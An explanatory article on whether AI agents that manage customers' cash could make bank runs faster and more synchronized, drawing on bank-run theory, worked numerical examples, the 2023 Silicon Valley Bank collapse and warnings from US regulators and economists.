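# AI agents and bank runs: could software that manages people's cash empty a bank in minutes?

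## How a bank run happens, and what an agent managing cash does

A bank run happens when many customers withdraw their deposits at the same time because they fear the bank will fail. Banks are vulnerable to runs because they take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, keep some of the money in cash and lend out the rest for years. This usually works because few customers want their money on the same day. When a large share of them do, the bank can fail within days, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023.

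Software may start to make some of those withdrawals. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user without direction at every step. Some agents have begun to attempt transactions in customers' bank accounts. In June 2026, Bill Foster, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives subcommittee on financial institutions, told Banking Dive he was worried about what would happen if everyone's agent had standing orders to pull the money out at the first rumour that the bank was in trouble. AI agents had not caused any known bank run by early December 2026. Whether they could depends first on why runs happen, and economists have had a good model of that for forty years.

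### Why a bank with good loans can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models savers who do not know when they will need their money. Each saver invests one unit at the first of three dates. The unit grows to R, which is more than one, if it stays in a long-term project until the last date, but is still worth only one if she withdraws it at the middle date. At the middle date each saver learns whether she must spend now or can wait. Nobody else can check which it is, so no insurer will sell her cover against needing cash early.

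A bank can supply that cover indirectly. It pools the savings and promises early leavers a little more than 1, which it funds by giving those who wait a little less than R. In an example from *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007), 100 depositors each put in 1 unit, and the project doubles in value if held to the end. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need cash early, and the bank pays each of them 1.28 at the middle date, using up 32 of its 100 units. The other 68 double to 136, so the 75 who wait get 1.813 each. Savers who dislike risk prefer this to holding the project themselves and getting either 1 or 2.

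Trouble starts when more than 25 people withdraw early. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early and each receives r₁, everyone who waits gets R(1 − r₁f)/(1 − f), or nothing if the early payments have used up the whole portfolio. The bank also has to pay people in the order they arrive, so it cannot reduce the payment to someone at the front of the queue, even if the queue behind her is long.

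Two outcomes are then possible. If patient depositors expect only the needy to withdraw, they wait, because waiting pays 1.813 and withdrawing pays 1.28. If they expect everybody to withdraw, they join the queue, because waiting pays nothing. Either way, their expectation comes true. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody gains by acting differently, given what the others do. The bank fails in the run even though the project in the model carries no risk. Diamond and Dybvig also showed that the service the bank provides is what makes it vulnerable. A bank that promised early leavers exactly one unit would be safe from runs, but its customers could do as well without it.

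The model does not determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Diamond and Dybvig wrote that the shift in expectations "could depend on almost anything", including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, or sunspots. Diamond later added that because a run needs a large change in beliefs, it takes a signal that nearly everyone sees and believes that others see. This condition matters a good deal for automated depositors. A newspaper story can therefore start a run even among readers who know it is wrong, because they expect other readers to act on it. He gave this as a reason for a bank to have a big lobby, since passers-by who see a queue in the street may take it for a run.

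### A bank with 100 depositors

A simpler example is a bank with 100 depositors who have each deposited $1. It keeps $20 in cash and has lent out $80. Every dollar of loans will repay $1.05 at maturity, but the bank would get only $0.70 for it if it had to sell today. The bank has no shareholders' capital and promises no interest. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model, the depositors own the bank, and those who leave their money in share whatever is left at the end.

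The loans are good. If nobody withdraws early, the bank ends up with $20 in cash and $84 in repayments, against $100 of deposits.

Now let n depositors withdraw. The first 20 take the cash and do no harm. Each withdrawal after that forces the bank to raise a dollar by selling loans, and at 70 cents it must sell about $1.43 of them, which would have repaid $1.50 at maturity. So the bank has 84 − 1.5(n − 20) left for the 100 − n people who stayed. It can pay them in full only while

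84 − 1.5(n − 20) ≥ 100 − n,

which works out at n ≤ 28.

| Depositors who withdraw | Cash raised by selling loans | Left at maturity | Each stayer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | $84 | $1.05 |
| 28 | $8 | $72 | $1.00 |
| 40 | $20 | $54 | $0.90 |
| 60 | $40 | $24 | $0.60 |
| 76 | $56 | $0 | $0 |

The tipping point is the share of deposits withdrawn beyond which the bank can no longer fully repay the depositors who wait, which is 28 per cent in this example. A depositor who expects 20 of the 100 depositors to withdraw does better to wait, but if she expects 40 to withdraw, she does better to join them, even if she thinks the bank's loans are sound. If everyone tries to withdraw, the first 76 get their dollar and the last 24 get nothing. A depositor who waits while all the others withdraw is certain to get nothing. Runs also hurt people other than the depositors. According to Diamond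 and Dybvig, the main damage comes from banks calling in loans, which stops production.

The tipping point of 28 applies only to this example. It would rise to 46 if the bank held $40 in cash and $60 in loans, or to 44 if the bank kept its original mix but could sell its loans for 90 cents on the dollar. In Diamond's own example, where the bank loses nothing on an early sale but promises a bonus to people who withdraw early, the tipping point is about 56 per cent.

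Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024), in *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, observed that a bank facing slow withdrawals can look for other funding or sell assets, while fast withdrawals can bring it down before it has done either. In the example, the bank might get 90 cents instead of 70 if it had a week to find buyers. A faster run can therefore lower the tipping point as well as reach it sooner.

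### Illiquid or insolvent

A bank is solvent when its assets are worth more than it owes, and illiquid when it cannot turn those assets into cash in time without a heavy loss. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* describes the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model as both solvent and illiquid. The 100-depositor bank is too, because it owes $100 and is due to receive $104, but does not have enough cash on the day depositors ask for it.

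If each dollar of loans will repay only 90 cents, the bank will have $72 from its loans and $20 in cash against $100 of deposits. It is insolvent before anyone withdraws money, and the $8 loss will fall on someone other than the first depositors to leave. From outside, this bank can look much like one that is illiquid but solvent. A long enough run also turns an illiquid bank into an insolvent one, because the bank has to sell assets at a loss to pay depositors.

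Governments have two main remedies, and both address illiquidity. Deposit insurance is a public guarantee to repay a deposit, up to a limit, if the bank fails. A fully insured depositor gets her money back however many others withdraw, so she has no reason to join them. In Diamond and Dybvig's simplest case, the guarantee costs nothing because the promise alone prevents the run. They thought the state was the natural provider because it can raise taxes to honour the guarantee. Any part of a balance above the limit is an uninsured deposit, and its owner still faces the sums in the table.

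Central banks can also lend to a bank against its loans, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. The Federal Reserve does this through its discount window. A loan of $80 to the bank in the example would let it pay all 100 depositors, and the $84 its borrowers repay would cover the debt. When the assets are safe, this lending protects against runs nearly as well as insurance. When they are risky, Diamond and Dybvig judged it less dependable, because the central bank can refuse to lend, and depositors may run merely because they suspect it will. They pointed to the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent little as banks failed. Depositors have less reason to doubt insurance written into law, though Krogstrup and colleagues warned that wider coverage can weaken a bank's incentive to be careful and can cost the public a great deal.

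### How bad news starts a run

A model in which sunspots (random events unrelated to the bank's finances) can cause a run doesn't give the probability of one. *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) makes that probability calculable by changing what depositors know. In its model, the long-term project may fail, and it is more likely to succeed when the economy is stronger. Each depositor gets a slightly inaccurate signal of the state of the economy, which she uses to estimate how likely the project is to pay off and roughly what signals other depositors have received.

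If the news is terrible, a patient depositor withdraws even if all the others stay. If it is superb, she stays whatever the others do, because the bank can pay everyone. Between these extremes, her best choice depends on theirs. If her news is slightly better than terrible, she knows that some of the others have probably had terrible news and will withdraw, which gives her a reason to withdraw too. A depositor with slightly better news than hers must then take her likely withdrawal into account. The same reasoning works downwards from superb news. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that only one pattern of behaviour is consistent with this reasoning: patient depositors run if their news is below a single threshold and stay if it is above.

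Most runs in the model are still panics. In most cases where the news falls below the threshold, depositors leave only because they expect others to, and the bank would have survived had they all stayed. The news coordinates their expectations. This reconciles two older views, that runs follow bad news and that runs are failures of coordination. In the model, the more the bank promises to pay depositors who leave early, the milder the bad news that sets off a run.

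Two details also apply to software. First, as the bank's condition worsens, withdrawals spread from the few depositors who need cash to everyone, over a range only as wide as the error in depositors' readings of that condition. If their readings are almost identical, a very small worsening can turn an ordinary day into a full run. Second, the incentive to withdraw is strongest when the bank is just about to run out of money, which is around the 76th withdrawal in the 100-depositor example. After that, a place in the queue is worth less because some people in it will get nothing.

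Economists have since varied what the news is about. In *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, depositors receive signals about the price that loans would fetch if the bank called them early, which corresponds to the 70 cents above, and they run when the signal falls below a threshold. These results all assume idealised depositors who share one rule. Thresholds may vary widely among real people and among their agents.

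### From the news to the payment

A deposit-managing agent is an AI system that a customer has authorised to watch her bank balances and move money between accounts without asking each time. She gives it a standing instruction once, and the agent carries it out whenever its condition is met. A withdrawal trigger is a condition that makes the agent move money out of a bank, such as a certain level of bad news about that bank. Goldstein and Pauzner inferred a threshold from what a rational depositor would do, whereas with a withdrawal trigger, someone has written the threshold down or a language model has worked it out from a looser request.

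The four steps from news to payment are data, judgement, permission and the payment itself. Todd Phillips, who teaches at Georgia State University's business school, described most of them in an essay about how existing parts could fit together, not about a product in use.

The agent gets its data through open-finance interfaces, which are software connections from firms such as Plaid and MX that let an outside application read a customer's accounts and send orders to them. It needs other feeds for news about the bank itself. Krogstrup and colleagues noted that AI can quickly go through social media, the press, and banks' terms and conditions.

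The language model turns a request in plain words into code that the interfaces can execute. Some requests require little judgement from the model, such as one of Phillips's examples, an order to move $500 from savings whenever the current account drops below $100. A request to earn the most interest, or to keep the risk of loss as low as possible, requires more, because the model has to determine what counts as a better rate or a worrying bank. A customer who gives such an order may not know what would trigger a withdrawal.

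Even if a customer consents in advance, her bank has to accept the agent's order as hers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in Milan in November 2026 that large banks already see AI assistants trying to act in customers' accounts and cannot establish whether the customer agreed. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he named no banks and gave no count of incidents. He wanted banks to verify explicit consent for each action. Read strictly, this would rule out standing instructions, which are useful because the customer doesn't have to approve each transfer. The agent also needs an account to move the money into, and Krogstrup and colleagues doubted that identity checks would stop a tool from opening a new one once the customer had uploaded her documents and given it a mandate.

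Phillips named three payment networks, the long-established American network ACH and two instant ones, RTP and the Federal Reserve's FedNow. Noto and Marshall (2026) wrote in *Averting Risk Of AI Fraud Errors As Instant Payments Rise* that payments on the instant networks settle within milliseconds and cannot be reversed. If an agent misreads a rumour and moves money over one of these instant networks, it cannot get the money back by reversing the payment.

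A person with a banking app can read the same story and may be able to use the same networks. But she has to notice the story, decide it matters, log in, and have another account ready, and she may be asleep. An automatic cash sweep has none of these delays. Digit, an American savings app now called Oportun, studied each user's spending and moved spare cash from the current account into savings. It followed rigid rules written by its developers, and a sweep of that kind cannot react to a bank's press release. A deposit-managing agent can react to one with no more prompting than the sweep needs.

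In the bank with 100 depositors, the danger starts with the 29th withdrawal. If ten people withdraw cash that day for ordinary reasons, the bank reaches that point once the same story triggers withdrawals by nineteen agents.

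## What the bank runs of 2023 showed about speed

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) asked to withdraw about a quarter of its deposits in roughly eight hours. People, not software, made those decisions. Judging whether AI agents would be faster requires knowing why these people acted so quickly, and economists and regulators disagree about that. Some point to phones and social media, others to a small number of large depositors who knew one another.

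### From the announcement to the closure

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture-capital firms that invest in them. Its deposits grew from $103 billion in 2020 to $191 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage securities. These carry little risk of default, but their market price falls when interest rates rise, and rates went from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent that December.

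At the end of 2022, the securities that SVB meant to hold until they matured would have sold for $15.2 billion less than their value in its accounts, a loss almost as large as its $15.5 billion of equity. The bank would get its money back if depositors stayed until the securities matured, but if it had to sell them all at once, it would have almost nothing left beyond what it owed. SVB was therefore close to the line between illiquidity and insolvency.

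Money was already leaving SVB in 2022, though slowly. *Recession Readiness*, a San Francisco Fed supervisors' memo dated 1 December 2022, put the outflow over the first eleven months of the year at $49 billion, or 12.5 per cent of client balances. These figures include client money held outside the bank. Balances fell because venture funding had dried up and start-ups were spending their cash.

On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. It never completed the share sale. Silvergate, a bank that served crypto firms, announced the same day that it would wind down. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its official review, uninsured depositors took SVB's announcement as a sign of distress and began withdrawing on 9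 March.

A review by California's bank regulator, attached to its commissioner's Senate testimony (*Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett*, 2023), describes how that day unfolded. Messages about a run surged on social media and private message boards, and many venture capitalists suggested that companies withdraw their money. Withdrawals accelerated from the morning into the afternoon. SVB tried to pledge collateral to borrow more but could not do so in time. Customers requested about $42 billion, and the bank paid out about $36 billion. By the close of business, its cash balance was $958 million below zero.

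Withdrawal orders kept coming overnight. Between that evening and the next morning, SVB told its supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion of further withdrawals on 10 March. The state regulator closed the bank at 8:39 a.m. Pacific time that day. The $42 billion withdrawn on 9 March was about 25 per cent of SVB's $166 billion of deposits, and the expected $100 billion was about 60 per cent. If SVB had opened and been able to pay, about 85 per cent of its deposits would have gone in two days.

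On 9 March, SVB's customers asked to withdraw about $88 million a minute. At that pace, they would have needed 32 hours of banking time to request all the bank's deposits. To empty it in ten minutes, they would have had to request money about 190 times faster. A bank may also be unable to pay as fast as orders arrive. About $6 billion of the orders from 9 March were still in the queue when the regulator closed SVB.

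Customers also withdrew money from Signature Bank, First Republic and Credit Suisse in early 2023, but only Signature lost it at anything like SVB's pace. Signature, in New York, lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours on 10 March, and regulators closed it two days later. First Republic, in San Francisco, lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter but survived until 1 May. Credit Suisse had been losing clients since the previous year. About 61 billion francs of client assets left it in the first quarter, and UBS agreed to take it over that same quarter.

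### How much faster than earlier runs

The largest American bank run before SVB was at Washington Mutual in 2008. The California review compared the two using work by Jonathan Rose, the Federal Reserve's historian.

| Run | Time | Amount | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 16 days | $18.7 billion | 10.1% |
| Washington Mutual, worst day | 1 day | $2.8 billion | about 1.5% |
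| SVB, 9 March 2023 | about 8 hours | $42 billion requested | about 25% |
| SVB, 10 March 2023 | 1 day (expected) | over $100 billion | about 60% |

The two banks had deposits of similar size, so size does not explain the difference in dollars. In 2008, regulators treated a loss of about 2 per cent of deposits in a day as a stress scenario, and SVB's customers asked for twelve times that share.

California DFPI (2023), the regulator that Hewlett headed, concluded that digital banking and social media had increased both the volume and the speed of the run. It noted that the first full banking app appeared in 2011, after the last crisis. The largest failures of that crisis had taken weeks, while SVB's took a day. But this before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of phones, because other things had also changed and SVB's depositors were very unlike Washington Mutual's.

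Rose (2023), in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, gave a reason to doubt that technology explains most of the added speed of the 2023 runs. The worst American runs between the Depression and 2023 came in 1984, when Continental Illinois nearly collapsed, and in 2008. Most of the money withdrawn from the largest banks in those runs belonged to big corporations, which had been able to withdraw electronically since the late 1970s. Rose accepted that technology explains some of the added speed, but thought it had probably made withdrawals much faster only for households and small businesses.

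SVB's customers don't fit neatly into that division. A start-up that has just raised $20 million has as much in the bank as a much larger company, but may have ten employees and no treasury department. Online banking might have made a big difference to such a firm, though it would have made little to a large company. Rose's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that phones speed up every run than against the claim that they sped up SVB's.

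### Who took the money out

Depositors who run on a bank today wire their money to another bank, and each wire leaves a record. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used those records to identify the banks that suffered runs in March 2023. According to a presentation of the work by Cipriani and colleagues, each record gives the date and time, the sending bank, the receiving bank and the amount. The data cover all banks, including those without listed shares and those that survived. A study of failed banks alone could not show why other banks with the same weaknesses survived.

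The researchers looked for days when a bank's net outflow of payments was far larger than normal for that bank. They identified 22 runs, although only two banks failed at the time. The unusual outflows occurred on only two days, Friday 10 March and Monday 13 March. They stopped on the 14th as abruptly as they had started, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog.

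A fairly small number of large depositors drove these runs, moving their money to the very largest banks or out of the banking system. A bank would lose $42 billion if 4,200 customers withdrew $10 million each. At $250,000 each, the same loss would take 168,000 customers. That many customers would be harder to alarm at the same moment, and they would have little reason to leave because deposit insurance covers at least $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

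Banks with weak balance sheets were more likely to suffer a run, but in an earlier version of the paper, Cipriani and colleagues found that many similarly weak banks had no run, and that the banks with runs were disproportionately publicly traded. They took this as evidence of coordination. Every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others can see it too, which is the kind of signal Diamond thought a run needed. Depositors at an unlisted bank with the same losses have no share price to watch. But the wire records don't include what a depositor had read before she sent the money, or whether she used a phone.

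### What the depositors had to fear

Rising rates had hurt almost every American bank, not just SVB. In *Monetary Tightening and US Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues revalued banks' assets at market prices to reflect the rise in rates from early 2022 to early 2023. Asset values fell by an average of 10 per cent, or about $2 trillion across the system. They also built a model in which such losses can cause a self-fulfilling run even if the bank can immediately sell all its assets at full market price.

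That is a different danger from the one in the 100-depositor bank, which got into trouble because it had to sell good loans for 70 cents on the dollar. Suppose instead that a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each and pays them no interest. It owns bonds that it can sell today for $94, a fair price, or hold until they repay $103.40. If everyone stays, the bank can pay everyone. If n depositors leave today, it has to sell n dollars' worth of bonds, and the rest grow by 10 per cent. It can pay the stayers in full only while

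1.1 × (94 − n) ≥ 100 − n,

which works out at n ≤ 34. The bank covers its loss by earning interest on money that costs it nothing, and each depositor who leaves takes some of that free funding with her. More time to find buyers would not help, because the bank is already getting the right price. Slowing this run down would protect the bank only if some depositors changed their minds in the meantime.

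The example also shows why uninsured deposits matter. If only 30 of the 100 depositors were uninsured and the insured ones stayed put, a run could never reach the 35th withdrawal, so the uninsured depositors would have no reason to fear one another. If 94 were uninsured, a run could reach that point, and they would have good reason to fear one another. At the end of 2022, uninsured deposits made up 94 per cent of the total at SVB's parent company and 41 per cent at other large banking groups, according to the Federal Reserve. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave particular weight to uninsured funding, together with asset losses and low capital, when judging which banks were fragile.

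These figures help explain why a run was possible, but not why it took one day, because SVB had reported its losses for months and its depositors had been uninsured for years.

### Phones or connected depositors

The most direct evidence for social media's role comes from *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, an April 2023 draft by Anthony Cookson and four co-authors. Hewlett's department cited it in its review. The researchers used comprehensive Twitter data to measure how exposed each bank had been to discussion on the platform before the run. Banks with more exposure lost more of their stock-market value during the run, even after the researchers allowed for unrealised losses and uninsured deposits. Social media also made those two weaknesses more damaging.

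That study measured damage by share price, but the investors who sell a bank's shares are often not the depositors who withdraw money from it. Falling share prices may have alarmed depositors, as Cipriani's finding about listed banks suggests, but they are weaker evidence of a run than wire transfers are. Banks that people discuss on Twitter may also share something the study did not measure, such as customers who work in technology.

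The ABA Banking Journal (2025) described a New York Fed study which found that press coverage in the 2023 crisis helped investors focus on the same few banks, even when it repeated old news, and that this kept the trouble from spreading more widely. The study is again about investors, but it fits the theory that a signal can coordinate people without telling them anything new.

Kelly and Rose (2025), in *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, rejected much of the usual story. Rose, a historian, had compared the speeds of the runs two years earlier. They argued that the crisis was a reaction to banks that had built their business around crypto firms and venture capital, two sectors that had been under pressure for a year. In their view, this business model identifies the affected banks more precisely than balance-sheet measures do, and supervisors should watch business models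 and institutional depositors. Campbell, in *Crypto and VC firms led to SVB's failure, researchers say*, reported that they considered it misguided to hold, as the popular account does, that social media prompted customers to withdraw their money on their phones.

The evidence on large depositors is stronger, because it comes from the payments themselves, at nearly every bank that might have had a run. It also explains why SVB had a run when most banks did not. Phones cannot explain that difference, because customers of thousands of American banks had banking apps in March 2023. SVB stood out because its customers worked in one industry, held balances far above the insurance limit and took advice from the same investors. More than half of SVB's deposits came from companies backed by venture capital.

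But connected depositors still need a way to reach one another, and in 2023 much of that contact was online. The Federal Reserve blamed both social media and the network of venture investors, but did not estimate how much each contributed. In 1984, a venture capitalist might have told thirty companies by telephone to move their cash, but it would have taken her longer and fewer strangers would have heard about it. Online messages probably shortened the run, though nobody has measured by how many hours. The concentration of large uninsured balances made it possible for so much money to leave at once.

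### What this means for agents

If easier communication and quicker payments were the main reason this run was so fast, agents would continue a trend. Even in this run, withdrawals began on 9 March, the day after the announcement. An agent set to withdraw on such news could have acted the same evening, or at least had its order waiting until the payment systems allowed it. If so, each delay that software removes would make the next run faster, and wide use of agents by ordinary customers would be a worry in itself.

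If large depositors were the main cause, the number of agents matters less than whose money they manage. A few thousand agents in company finance departments could add a great deal to the danger, since in the arithmetic above 4,200 withdrawals of $10 million are enough, while a million agents managing fully insured household balances would add little. Downloads of a consumer app would therefore be a poor measure of the risk for supervisors. Large companies have been able to send money electronically for more than forty years, so an agent would save them little time on the payment itself, but it could shorten the time they take to notice the news and decide what to do.

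Agents might also change which banks are at risk. In 2023, depositors mostly did not run on unlisted banks whose published accounts were equally weak, perhaps because no falling share price drew attention to them. An agent that reads every bank's accounts would not need a falling share price to notice a weak bank. It could move money out of weak banks that human depositors had overlooked, or leave money in a sound bank whose shares had fallen in a general panic. The 2023 runs do not show which is more likely.

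The 2023 runs show that depositors can coordinate within hours without shared software. SVB's customers needed only a public announcement, a common set of advisers and a reason to fear being the last to withdraw. Those conditions would still exist if every agent used a different model and rule. So a future run as fast as SVB's would not be proof that agents caused it, even if many of the depositors had been using them.

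## The case that agents would make runs faster and simultaneous

SVB's customers needed only hours to coordinate, but each still had to notice the news, decide to leave and order the payment. In his Milan speech on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr argued that AI agents could do all of this for them. An agent could spot a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of instability at the customer's bank, and move her money at once. Infobae reported him as saying that bank runs could unfold in minutes if many customers used similar agents. Banks would then lose deposits faster than they could raise cash, and supervisors would have too little time to step in.

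The agents in this argument are working properly. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reported that Barr was worried about "even legitimate AI agents" acting for ordinary bank customers. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten*, he was concerned about the stability of the whole system, not the risk to any one user. Each customer may be better off with an agent that withdraws her money early, just as each depositor in Diamond and Dybvig's model does better by joining a run she expects.

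SVB had most of a day on 9 March 2023 to pledge collateral for more borrowing, and that was not enough time. It would have had only ten minutes if the same withdrawals had happened that quickly.

Bill Foster had given a similar warning on 4 June 2026 to the leaders of the Federal Reserve and three other federal banking regulators. He told them he did not think the country was prepared for "an agentic AI bank run", and that with AI agents SVB could have failed in seconds instead of hours. In his interview with Banking Dive, he described a run that begins at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. He thought only the Federal Reserve, lending through its discount window, could stop a run on a medium-sized bank. He wanted regulators to have real-time dashboards because the Fed might be working from a three-month-old call report, a bank's quarterly statement of its finances. He also said that rumours could start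 runs on quite small banks, and that some insurers and issuers of stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value) could suffer runs too.

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, had told Foster's subcommittee much the same on 11 December 2025. *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the hearing, quotes him as saying that once AI systems spot a weakness, "it'll be seconds, not minutes, before the deposits run out the door". His exact words are uncertain, because Citizen Portal warns that its summaries contain mistakes and this one gets the names of two other witnesses wrong.

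The hearing was about bank capital (House Financial Services Committee, *Right-Sizing the U.S. Capital Framework*, 2025). *Written testimony of Simon Johnson* (2025) begins with the importance of capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors bear any. According to Citizen Portal, Johnson wanted regulators to study what agents might do before regulators lowered capital requirements for large banks. In the example of the bank with 100 depositors, if shareholders put in $5 and the bank lent it on the same terms as the rest, the tipping point would rise from 28 withdrawals to 38. That would be a real gain in a run lasting days, but in a run lasting a minute, the ten extra withdrawals might take six seconds. The witnesses agreed that capital could not replace deposit insurance and ways of getting cash to banks.

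Barr's minutes and Johnson's seconds come from scenarios. Agents have not emptied a bank, and the three men are not reported to have offered a calculation. In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026), experts doubted that agents would sweep consumers' deposits out of banks any time soon, because of technical hurdles and customers' inertia. In a Federal Reserve survey published three days before Barr's speech, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. CNA listed the worries as cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a fall in those companies' earnings, which would hurt share prices, but did not mention deposit runs.

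Software agents could easily request in one minute what SVB's customers requested on 9 March. With withdrawals of $10 million each, they would have to issue 70 orders a second. A bank might struggle to pay them that quickly, since SVB could not keep up with its orders even over a whole day.

In this scenario, agents would react sooner than people, react alike because they run on a few shared models, and act without hesitation. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

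### Shorter reaction time

Suppose news makes all 100 depositors of the example bank decide to leave. If they withdraw their money at times spread evenly over two days, the 29th withdrawal, the first past the tipping point, comes after about 14 hours. If their agents withdraw the money over two minutes, also evenly spread, it comes after about 35 seconds. The same depositors leave in both cases and the bank's loans are equally good, but with agents the bank has much less time to borrow against those loans or find a buyer for them.

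Speed may also affect whether a run happens at all. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argued that an AI system's many possible responses to a shock come down to two, running or staying. Those who run first lose least, so a system that concludes a crisis is coming should leave as fast as it can. Because AI can analyse and act quickly, they expected crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

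Their model makes part of this argument exact. It describes traders who decide whether to run or stay, and a crisis follows if the share who get out is greater than θ, the strength of the system. For a bank, θ would be the tipping point, which is 0.28 in the example with 100 depositors. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, and brings in b if there is no crisis. People who try to run succeed only with probability p, because they are slow, while AI agents always succeed. If AI agents make up a share µ of the traders, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below

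θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ].

The term in square brackets is the share of traders who would get out if everyone tried. A trader undecided between running and staying doesn't know how many others will run, and treats every outflow from zero up to that maximum as equally likely. She therefore puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ divided by that maximum. At θ*, b times that chance equals c.

If b is 10, c is 4 and p is one half, θ* is 0.2 with no AI agents, so the example bank, at 0.28, is safe. If half the traders are agents, θ* rises to 0.3 and the same bank suffers a run. The bank becomes vulnerable once agents make up more than 40 per cent of traders. These numbers are illustrative, and Danielsson and Uthemann did not estimate any of them from data.

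An uninsured depositor usually has less to gain by staying than the trader in this illustration. She may earn a little interest and avoid some paperwork, but she could lose a large part of her balance. That puts c/b close to 1 and θ* close to the bracketed term. For such depositors, the model implies that banks survive bad news largely because many customers who want to leave don't manage to. If so, agents would remove that protection.

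The model doesn't measure time, because each trader decides only once. The estimate of minutes comes from financial markets, particularly the Flash Crash of 2010, when fast trading programs contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. The comparison is imperfect. A falling share price makes selling less attractive and eventually brings in buyers, but a deposit pays out in full until the bank runs short, so depositors have no such reason to hold back. On the other hand, a share sale needs only a willing buyer, while a bank has to find the cash for every withdrawal and can fall behind with its payments.

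### Similar reactions from a few shared models

Fast agents would withdraw together only if their triggers were similar. Suppose the example bank's condition worsens steadily over 30 days, and each of its 100 depositors has an agent that withdraws within a second of its trigger being met. If the triggers are spread evenly over the 30 days, three or four agents withdraw each day, and the bank passes its tipping point on the ninth day. If all 100 agents have the same trigger, they withdraw within a second of each other. The second case is a synchronized withdrawal, in which many depositors' money leaves one bank at nearly the same time because their agents react alike.

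Johnson thought the small number of large AI models and the use of common algorithms could make many market participants behave in the same way. *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, named bank runs as a possible result when agents with similar algorithms and training data react almost identically. The institute also worried about reliance on a few providers, because a fault or security breach at one of them could affect many customers' agents together. Such a failure could start a run without any news about the bank.

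Danielsson and Uthemann added that different AI systems may still use the same information, because Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global supply standard data to many financial institutions and regulation makes those institutions collect similar data. In their model, a precise enough public signal lets traders coordinate without talking to one another. More than one outcome is then possible, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

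Agents could also react alike because they have all judged a bank correctly. Danielsson and Uthemann expected AI to read the state of the system more accurately than people do. In the model, greater accuracy doesn't change θ*, but it makes runs more complete, because fewer traders leave by mistake above θ* and fewer stay by mistake below it. Two agents from rival companies, built on different AI models, would then withdraw from the same weak bank on the same day because both had understood its accounts. Spreading their business among more AI providers would protect customers against a shared error, but not against a run by agents that had each judged the bank correctly.

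These two arguments conflict. Traders coordinate on a public signal when it is precise relative to their private information. If AI gives each trader better private information, the public signal matters less, and the model moves back towards a single predictable outcome. Danielsson and Uthemann assumed that AI systems would give more weight to common sources. Whether that holds for agents that manage deposits depends on what the agents read, which cannot be determined from the model.

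A scenario in Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, replays SVB's last days with agents in place of venture capitalists. A large share of the bank's uninsured depositors have told their agents to minimize the risk of loss. The agents read the bank's press release and financial statements, find that it has become riskier and move the money to other banks. They don't communicate, and each acts on its own customer's needs, but they leave together because they have similar instructions and read the same documents. The scenario fits SVB, which had real weaknesses and mostly uninsured deposits, much better than it would fit a bank with mostly insured deposits.

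### No human hesitation

Hesitation can prevent a withdrawal altogether, whereas delay only postpones it. Suppose 40 depositors of the example bank read a worrying story and think they should move their money. Fifteen never do, because they wait for the bank's explanation, dislike the paperwork or forget. The other 25 withdraw, which is below the tipping point, so everyone who stays gets their money back. If agents withdraw for all 40, the bank passes the tipping point and those who stay get 90 cents on the dollar, as the earlier table shows.

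The bank in the second case fails its depositors even if the agents take a week, so hesitation may matter more than reaction time, although officials usually describe the danger in terms of speed. Slower payments would therefore not fully undo the effect of agents that always carry out their instructions.

The same agents could respond to a false alarm. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes a run that begins with stolen accounts, false balance information or blocked payments. Customers who think their money is unsafe move it, and company treasury systems or AI agents set to respond to risk alerts may do the same "without waiting for human judgment". A finance director who sees a balance of zero might call the bank first. An agent could make the same check, but only if someone has instructed it to or its model generates that step unprompted.

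Danielsson and Uthemann likewise thought a small, coordinated dose of false information could shift beliefs enough to start a run. They also expected AI to be least reliable in a crisis, because it learns from past data and each crisis differs in its details from earlier ones. An agent could earn people's trust by managing their deposits sensibly for years without ever having to judge whether a bank was about to fail, and it may then fail when its decision matters most.

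But agents could sometimes be calmer than people. Danielsson and Uthemann expected AI to absorb small shocks and reduce everyday volatility while making extreme events worse. For deposits, this could mean that fewer customers leave a sound bank over a minor news story, but more leave at the same time once their agents judge the danger to be real.

### Which officials have warned about deposits

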